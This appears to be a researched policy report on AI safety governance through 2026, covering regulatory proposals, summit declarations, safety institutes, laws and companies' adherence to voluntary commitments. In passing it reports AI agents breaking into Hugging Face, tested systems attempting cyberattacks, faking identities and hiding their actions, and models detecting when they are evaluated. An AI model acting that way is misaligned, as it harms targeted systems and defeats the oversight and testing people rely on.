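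Perplexity is attractive because developers can calculate it for any language model without writing a special exam, but it has serious drawbacks as a basis for rules. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

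Using perplexity to compare AI with people has another problem. In a 2022 experiment by Redwood Research, a safety research group, people were worse at predicting the next word than fairly small language models, even though those models were far less capable than people in most other ways. A perplexity score can help rank models, but it cannot by itself show how much smarter than people a model is.

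| Question | Amodei, June | Amodei, November | Altman and Brockman, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would set the limits? | Legislators | Legislators and a qualified agency | Developers, through shared standards, with the larger question left to society |
| Which models would they cover? | Those above a threshold of computing power | Frontier models, with further limits above set levels of capability | Those that reach set levels of capability |
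| What could they stop? | Release | Release, training and internal use | Progress past a threshold without sufficient safeguards |
| Would there be a wait before a new model helps to build the next? | No | Yes, 60 to 90 days at first | No |
| Would there be a limit relative to human intelligence? | No | No | Yes, one that changes over time |

According to Diario TI, the two November proposals differ mainly in who decides. Altman and Brockman gave governments no specific role and did not explain where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and wrote that the details would matter a lot. Amodei answered more of these questions in his outline. He argued that self-regulation could not be enough because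 a single company that defected could endanger the public.

OpenAI ends its essay by declaring that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. This is worded as a commitment, but it fails most of the tests for a precise pledge. OpenAI doesn't say how outsiders could tell that people were losing control, and it would itself decide whether to continue. Thresholds could eventually make the promise meaningful if someone independent set and checked them.

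Some critics wanted to go much further than either proposal. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules were in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, objected to Amodei's approach on technical grounds. They argued that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a particular model may pose in future, so regulators who approve models one at a time could give dangerous ones a "stamp of approval". If they are right, the testing rule could lead to means–ends decoupling, in which regulators carry out every required test without making the public safer.

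Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supported much of the plan but wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that every relevant country joined. Amodei objects that authoritarian states would get ahead, which is a reason not to pause unilaterally. If he would also oppose a joint pause, his case must depend on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation for that belief in the essay.

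### Do the signatories speak for AI researchers?

Surveys are a better guide to opinion than open letters because they also include people who disagree. Even 1,386 signatures from frontier companies come from a small minority of their staff, since those companies include Google and Meta, which employ very many people. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen the letter.

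AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers in late 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. About 15% of those contacted took part, 2,778 in total. Around 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had at the time, compared with about half in a similar survey in 2016.

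So most of the researchers who answered wanted more safety research, which was the request made in 2015. But the survey's definition of safety research was broad and included work on preventing bias, so some of the 70% may have wanted more research on discrimination and had little interest in catastrophe.

The respondents were far more divided about slowing down. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% the current rate. The people who signed the pause letter that year were therefore in the minority, though not a tiny one. The extinction statement had wider support. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

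The survey's answers may be skewed, because people who worry about AI may have been more willing to complete a survey about its future, or less willing if they disliked the organisers. Opinion may also have changed since the survey, which took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *Visions, Values, Voices* and found them more optimistic about the technology than the public. Company heads' warnings of catastrophe should not be taken as evidence that most of the profession is alarmed.

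LeCun is the best-known dissenter. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity's existence was "complete B.S." He argues that language models lack a real understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well, so they will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks engineers will need a different design and can make it safe as they develop it, much as they gradually made jet engines reliable. By this reasoning, it makes little sense to regulate research now to prevent dangers from machines nobody knows how to build.

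The Hugging Face incident weakens the last step of this argument. AI agents attacked a real company without anything like a full human understanding of the world, so language models can be dangerous even if they can't reach human-level intelligence. But the incident doesn't refute LeCun's view that they are far from able to threaten humanity's existence, because it was an attack on computer systems that people contained.

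Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares much of LeCun's doubt about language models but draws a different conclusion about policy. He signed the pause letter, and in May 2023 he argued for stronger oversight at the Senate hearing where Altman also testified. He doubts that superintelligence is near but still wants government to test AI models before companies release them. He thinks unreliable systems are dangerous when they are widely used and people trust them.

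## What have governments said, and what did they set up?

Governments have signed non-binding declarations at four AI summits since 2023. They have founded institutes that test AI models and commissioned an international scientific report. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that developers must obey. By December 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was calling for a global agreement on AI safety, while President Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected international control.

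### Four summits

The series began at Bletchley Park in England as the AI Safety Summit. Later hosts called their meetings the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit. The table's counts of "safety" exclude titles and headings.

| Summit | Who signed | What they wrote about severe risk | Uses of "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 12 |
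| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU, without China | AI brings a "broad range of risks", with no details | 8 |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | AI could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight | 20 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Dozens of countries, including France, China and India, but not the United States or the UK | Nothing about catastrophe | A few |
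| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, the UK, China and Russia | Nothing, and the word "risk" does not appear | 0 |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is the only one of these texts in which both the United States and China acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe. The signatories wrote that people might misuse the most capable models or lose control of them, partly because nobody fully understands what such models can do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, so the declaration covers AI ethics as well as AI safety.

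The actions they agreed to were much vaguer. They resolved to cooperate, support research and develop policies based on risk, but each country could choose its own approach and there were no deadlines. Binding regulation was not one of the summit's goals, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted it, wanted to understand AI fully before regulating it.

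At Bletchley, Western governments and a few Asian ones also made a separate, more concrete agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test new models before and after release. China was not part of it because the hosts had not invited it to the second day's more sensitive sessions, according to Prothom Alo's *UN chief leads calls for ‘united’ response to AI threats*.

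In Seoul the leaders and the ministers signed different texts. The leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), named safety, innovation and inclusivity as three related goals. The ministers' statement the next day was far more detailed. It appears in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) and describes AI systems that deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without permission.

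The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. This was the closest governments came, in anything they wrote at the four summits, to a pledge that outsiders could check, because it named a subject and a date. But the ministers called it only a plan and an "ambition", and the Paris statement contains no thresholds. Companies at Seoul promised to set their own thresholds.

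In Paris the United States and the UK refused to sign the summit's declaration. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The British government cited national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, also urged countries not to sign, but because it thought the text vague and unambitious, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", as the Washington think tank CSIS reports in *France's AI Action Summit*.

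The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI to more countries. In a short passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", the signatories recognise the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

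The New Delhi declaration has by far the most signatories and the least content about danger. The two are probably related, since a government gives up little by signing a text that requires nothing of it. The United States signed even though Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that his country "totally reject[s]" global governance of AI. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, suggests that the signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation.

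Brookings describes the summits' focus as shifting from safety to action, and then to spreading AI around the world. It attributes the change partly to poorer countries' fear that high costs and regulation will shut them out of AI. India opened its summit to 300,000 people, and the Brookings authors thought it resembled a trade show more than a policy conference. A country with little computing power of its own has good reason to ask for access first. Such countries had little say at Bletchley, where the guest list was short.

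### What the count of "safety" shows

The fall from 12 uses of "safety" in the Bletchley text to none in the New Delhi text is good evidence that the diplomats' agenda changed. They negotiate such texts closely, so a word in the first summit's name is unlikely to have dropped out by accident. The New Delhi text also doesn't use "risk", which is further evidence of the change.

Smaller differences in how often these texts use "safety" mean less. The Seoul leaders' declaration uses the word 8 times and the Bletchley declaration 12 times, but the Seoul text is only a little over half as long, so its rate per 1,000 words is slightly higher. About half of the Seoul uses are also parts of names, such as "AI Safety Summit". Counting only the leaders' declaration would also miss the ministers' statement, which uses "safety" 20 times and describes severe risks much more fully.

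Counting uses of "safe" also misses words with overlapping meanings, such as "secure" and "robust", and doesn't measure what governments do. The British government signed the New Delhi declaration in the same month that it released a 220-page report on AI safety, and it was still running one of the largest safety research teams in the world. In Paris it had refused to sign a text that did mention safety. Whether a government signs a summit declaration is therefore a poor guide to how much work it does on AI safety.

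### The safety institutes and their new names

The UK and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It says its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before their wider release. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reported that in recent tests AI systems attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid what they had done, all without instructions to do so.

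The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This brought its work closer to AI safety in the narrow sense. The change was a loss for people who define AI safety broadly, but very little of one for those mainly worried about catastrophe.

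The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. This was a bigger change of language, because the new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". The change came from an administration whose vice president had complained in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety". According to Brookings, the center still convened the international network of safety institutes in early 2026. It was also developing security standards for AI agents.

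That network began with an annex to the Seoul Declaration, in which the leaders stated a "shared ambition" to build it and listed steps it "may" take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and designing tests together. Members have since made agreements in pairs. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share research findings and good practice in testing, and in June the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on developing advanced AI safely, according to the AI Security Institute.

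The British institute depends on companies' cooperation and has no legal power to block a model. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a committee of the UK Parliament asked the government in a published letter whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. By September, officials had told developers that Britain expected full visibility of new models and had threatened to legislate if developers did not provide it.

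### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, Sunak also announced a panel of experts, inspired by the UN's panel on climate change, to review the science of AI. Bengio agreed to lead it. The panel published an interim report in time for the Seoul summit, its first full report in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. One hundred experts contributed to the second, according to *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

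The 2026 edition covers risks ranging from faked videos and job losses to new biological weapons. It describes how criminals and spies increasingly use AI in real cyberattacks. It also describes how models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. This is a problem for the institutes because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass and still be dangerous afterwards.

Companies had made more safety commitments in the year before the report, but Bengio told Transformer that measures to reduce the risks were falling behind. His example was an attack in late 2025 in which a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He said the ability of language models to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. According to Brookings, the report also acknowledges that many benchmarks are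 immature and that the evidence has large gaps.

The report contains no policy recommendations. This probably helps it keep the support of governments that disagree about regulation, and it leaves them free to accept the findings and do nothing. Bengio said the evidence puts "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Two weeks after the report came out, he presented it at the summit in New Delhi, where the governments signed a declaration that mentions neither safety nor risk.

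### What has become law

The European Union has the strictest rules now in force. Its AI Act has imposed legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the company, and order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

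In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. California's law is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November 2026, according to the public broadcaster WXXI News.

| Law | Whom the strictest duties bind | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", normally those that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train | Test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce its risks; report serious incidents; protect it from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
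| California (SB 53) | Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

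Frontier companies had promised many of these things before any law required them. Several had published frontier safety frameworks, for example, but a company could ignore or delete its own without breaking the law. In California, the state's attorney general can now sue a large developer that departs from its published framework. The developer may still change the framework, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes the state more likely to learn of a breach.

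Rules of this kind are well suited to preventing policy–practice decoupling, because an official can compare what a company wrote with what it did. They are weaker against means–ends decoupling, because in California the company still writes its own framework. A developer could set a very high threshold for danger, follow its framework exactly and still release a risky model. The EU's rules are stronger here because officials can judge whether a company's measures are sufficient.

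Britain has passed no comparable law. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but by December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published on LabourList, a website for Labour supporters, complained about the delay, blamed it on competing priorities, and called for the AI Security Institute to enforce a ban on superintelligence. In 2026 a parliamentarian announced in PoliticsHome a separate bill that would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

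### Trump, Burnham and the search for an agreement

Just before the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the call, according to *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) in Ireland's The Journal. Norway and Finland led the initiative, and Germany, Canada and Ireland supported it.

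Trump told the assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, which he wanted everyone to call "super intelligence". He again called concerns about AI a "hoax". "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", he said, adding that the Department of Justice would watch it closely, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A few days later, he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies.

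He was also willing to talk to China. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, with another exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could be valuable in an emergency, for example if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other and each government suspected the other of ordering it. But the announcement didn't commit either country to slow AI development, and agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to limit what either may build.

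Burnham spoke a few hours after Trump and offered Britain as an "honest broker" to help draw up a single set of global standards. He did not join the Norwegian and Finnish initiative. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought he should have, since the countries behind it were Britain's "natural allies". Jones suggested that the government was reluctant to part ways with Washington partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. If he is right, Britain is limited in what it can say about regulation because the institute needs that access for its testing.

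Burnham's language was much stronger by 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose staff believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter is stronger evidence than a politician's warning because the institute tests the models itself and has no AI product to sell.

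The prime minister was also concerned about a cyberattack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, though investigators had not finished their work. He added that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

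- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These are aims rather than pledges, but some could be made precise fairly easily. California and New York already have deadlines for reporting incidents, and a G20 agreement could include one. The AI Security Institute was due to publish more detailed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

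Getting the United States to agree will be difficult. Trump's officials have signed an entirely voluntary declaration, so they might accept a voluntary compact, but the leaders who want binding measures would gain little from one. The G20's leaders also do not meet in Britain until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then.

At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass a cybersecurity bill. The bill would cover essential services and data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help Britain withstand an attack by AI, but it would not regulate how companies train frontier models. Burnham instead asked companies to be transparent and offered to have the institute evaluate their models.

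### What Congress could pass

The most far-reaching proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Sanders introduced in September after several companies' models had broken through safeguards. According to Common Dreams, the bill would ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Legislators would have to define this standard carefully, because models already surpass people at many tasks and fall short at others. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

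By then Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI safety. He argues for slowing AI down, but his account of the votes is simple arithmetic. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic a minority can use to block a vote. If Trump vetoes a bill, both houses need a two-thirds majority to override him.

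| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Veto, in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Veto, in the House | 290 | At least 250 | Up to 40 |

Winning over four Republican senators is feasible. Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action on AI, and Wiblin cites polling in which almost 80% of Republicans wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. Finding eleven senators and about 40 representatives who will defy a president of their own party is much harder. The figures in the table also depend on Democrats voting together, which they might not do on a ban that could shut down much of a large industry.

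Wiblin therefore expects narrower measures to do best. He thinks some, such as a requirement that companies protect their models from theft by China, could attract 70 or more senators. Whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and "kill switches" for AI systems may also have enough support to survive a veto. The whistleblower and reporting measures would extend duties that already exist in California to the whole country. But Congress could weaken the state laws. An industry draft circulated in October would have overridden some of them and let the federal government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of catastrophe.

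Congress can also attach AI measures to bills that the president can hardly refuse to sign. In early December the outgoing Congress was negotiating three export-control proposals for the annual defence bill, which must pass before the end of 2026. The proposals would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Amodei and OpenAI support all three. The proposals could slow Chinese developers, and Wiblin thinks tighter controls would strengthen America's position in negotiating a treaty. None of the three would require an American company to test a model or delay its release.

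Committees can hold hearings without the president's consent. From January, Democrats will be able to call company staff to testify under oath about which models their companies are training, how much computing power they use, and whether they have kept any alarming test results secret.

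## What did companies promise jointly, and did they keep to it?

AI companies have made four sets of joint safety commitments since 2023, and they only partly kept the first two. By the end of 2024, the companies that had made commitments to the White House could show they had done about half of what they promised. By May 2025, three months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies that signed commitments at Seoul had published the safety frameworks they promised. The third set, an EU code of practice, is the only one backed by law. Six companies signed the fourth with President Trump in September 2026, without setting any deadlines.

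### What the companies signed

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies promised to:

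- test their models for dangers by attacking them, with help from outside experts
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and pictures so that people can recognise them
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
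- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The first seven companies limited these promises to models more powerful than any then on the market. They meant to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more had joined by February 2025. The signatories include most of the large American developers, Mistral in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, and three Chinese companies. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris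 summit of February 2025.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a guide to complying with the EU AI Act that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Developers can sign it to show that they comply, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. More than two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the Act, and requires them to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model.

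The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. They agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board will oversee all of this.

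| Test | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | 16 companies | 20 companies | Companies that sign, though the AI Act also binds the others | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| To what act? | Eight commitments, some as broad as "protecting children" | Publish a framework, set thresholds, and stop if safeguards cannot keep risks below them | Assess and reduce severe risks, report on each model, report serious incidents | Run internal controls, an internal checking team, outside audits and a board committee |
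| By when? | No dates | The Paris summit for the framework, with no date for the rest | Model report by the time of release; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No dates |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody in particular | The EU's AI Office | An auditor or evaluator each company chooses |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Fines and other measures under the AI Act | Nothing |

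The only deadline for companies in the three purely voluntary texts was Seoul's deadline for frameworks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirement, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

The most thorough check of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. For example, they split the commitment to study risks to society into four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

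A company got one point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 that it had done what it promised, and no points otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

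The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. OpenAI's score is made up as follows:

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Average for all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | 17% or 23% |
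| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 5 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 35% |
| Total | 25 of 30 (83.3%) | 53% |

OpenAI missed five points, one each for a programme to detect insider threats, reports on its model's limitations, reports on appropriate uses, empowered trust and safety teams, and support for efforts to help citizens understand AI. No company got the point for that support.

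Adding up the points gives more weight to commitments with more indicators, so public reporting counts for seven points and rewards for reporting flaws for two. The results would change little if each commitment counted equally, with OpenAI scoring 85% and the average company 49%.

The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated content, overstates how well the companies did. Half of them did not make models that produce sound or pictures, and Wang and colleagues gave them the points because they had nothing to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged about 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

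Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the safeguards its developer has put around it, so the promise to secure them is one of the more important ones for preventing catastrophic misuse. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another. One of their charts gives Palantir three points, which exactly accounts for the difference. Either way, most companies scored zero.

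Companies did well on promises to do things they would probably have done anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. But only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the US government, through agreements that gave the American safety institute access to their models.

Wang and colleagues based all these scores on what companies chose to publish, not on press reports, leaks or outside analyses, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did something and didn't disclose it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies have the best reason to withhold details about security, since explaining how they guard their weights could help a thief. But for every security indicator, at least one company published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have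 disclosed more without much danger.

The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children for its work with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show that the commitments caused any of this behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

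### Who published a framework after Seoul

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports 12 published frameworks in May 2025, and there were still 12 when METR wrote *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that December. The companies with frameworks include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

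Eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices. Some of these companies no longer compete to build the most capable models, so their failure matters less for catastrophic risk than a failure by OpenAI or Google would, but the promise made no exception for companies that fell behind.

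METR's list shows who has published something. Soon after the Paris summit, the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' promises, also checked whether the documents did what the signatories had promised. It found that most of the original 16 signatories had not met every part of the commitments, according to a release reprinted in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral among those that fell short, although Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft.

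Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a French non-profit, examined the content of the 12 frameworks in more depth, using 65 criteria they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting what others already do.

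Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Some described their limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but gave no way to measure them. Many used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing major steps, including pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful to companies developing their own risk management than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account.

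A company can score low here without being careless. The nuclear and aviation industries developed their practices over decades, while a few AI companies had been writing frameworks for only about two years. The study also assessed what companies wrote, so a reckless company with a thorough document would outscore a cautious one with a short document.

The testing agreement made at Bletchley had a similar problem. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers had not yet given the UK's institute pre-release access to their models.

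### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, first to developers and paying subscribers and within days to anyone who used its Gemini app. Google did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model and the safety tests it has undergone. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul.

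Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and limited, meant to get feedback before the full launch. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when it made the model generally available.

Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and a fuller version at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind told TIME magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

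The critics had a strong case that Google had not served the purpose of the promises. People used the model for weeks before they could read how Google had tested it, and a release open to the general public is hard to describe as limited. But Google could defend itself on the wording. The White House signatories had promised to report on significant public releases without defining "significant" or setting a deadline. The Seoul signatories had promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done. They had also promised to be transparent about how they kept the commitments, but they could withhold sensitive commercial information and had set no date for publishing the rest.

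Google could also point out that it published its model card before the model became generally available in June. So nobody could show conclusively that the delay broke a promise, even though it defeated much of the purpose of a safety report. The signatories could have prevented the argument by promising to publish the report by the day the public could first use the model.

### The AI Safety Index

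The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers much more than the joint commitments. For the edition published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. Five of the companies answered the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

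| Company | Overall score and grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | B− |
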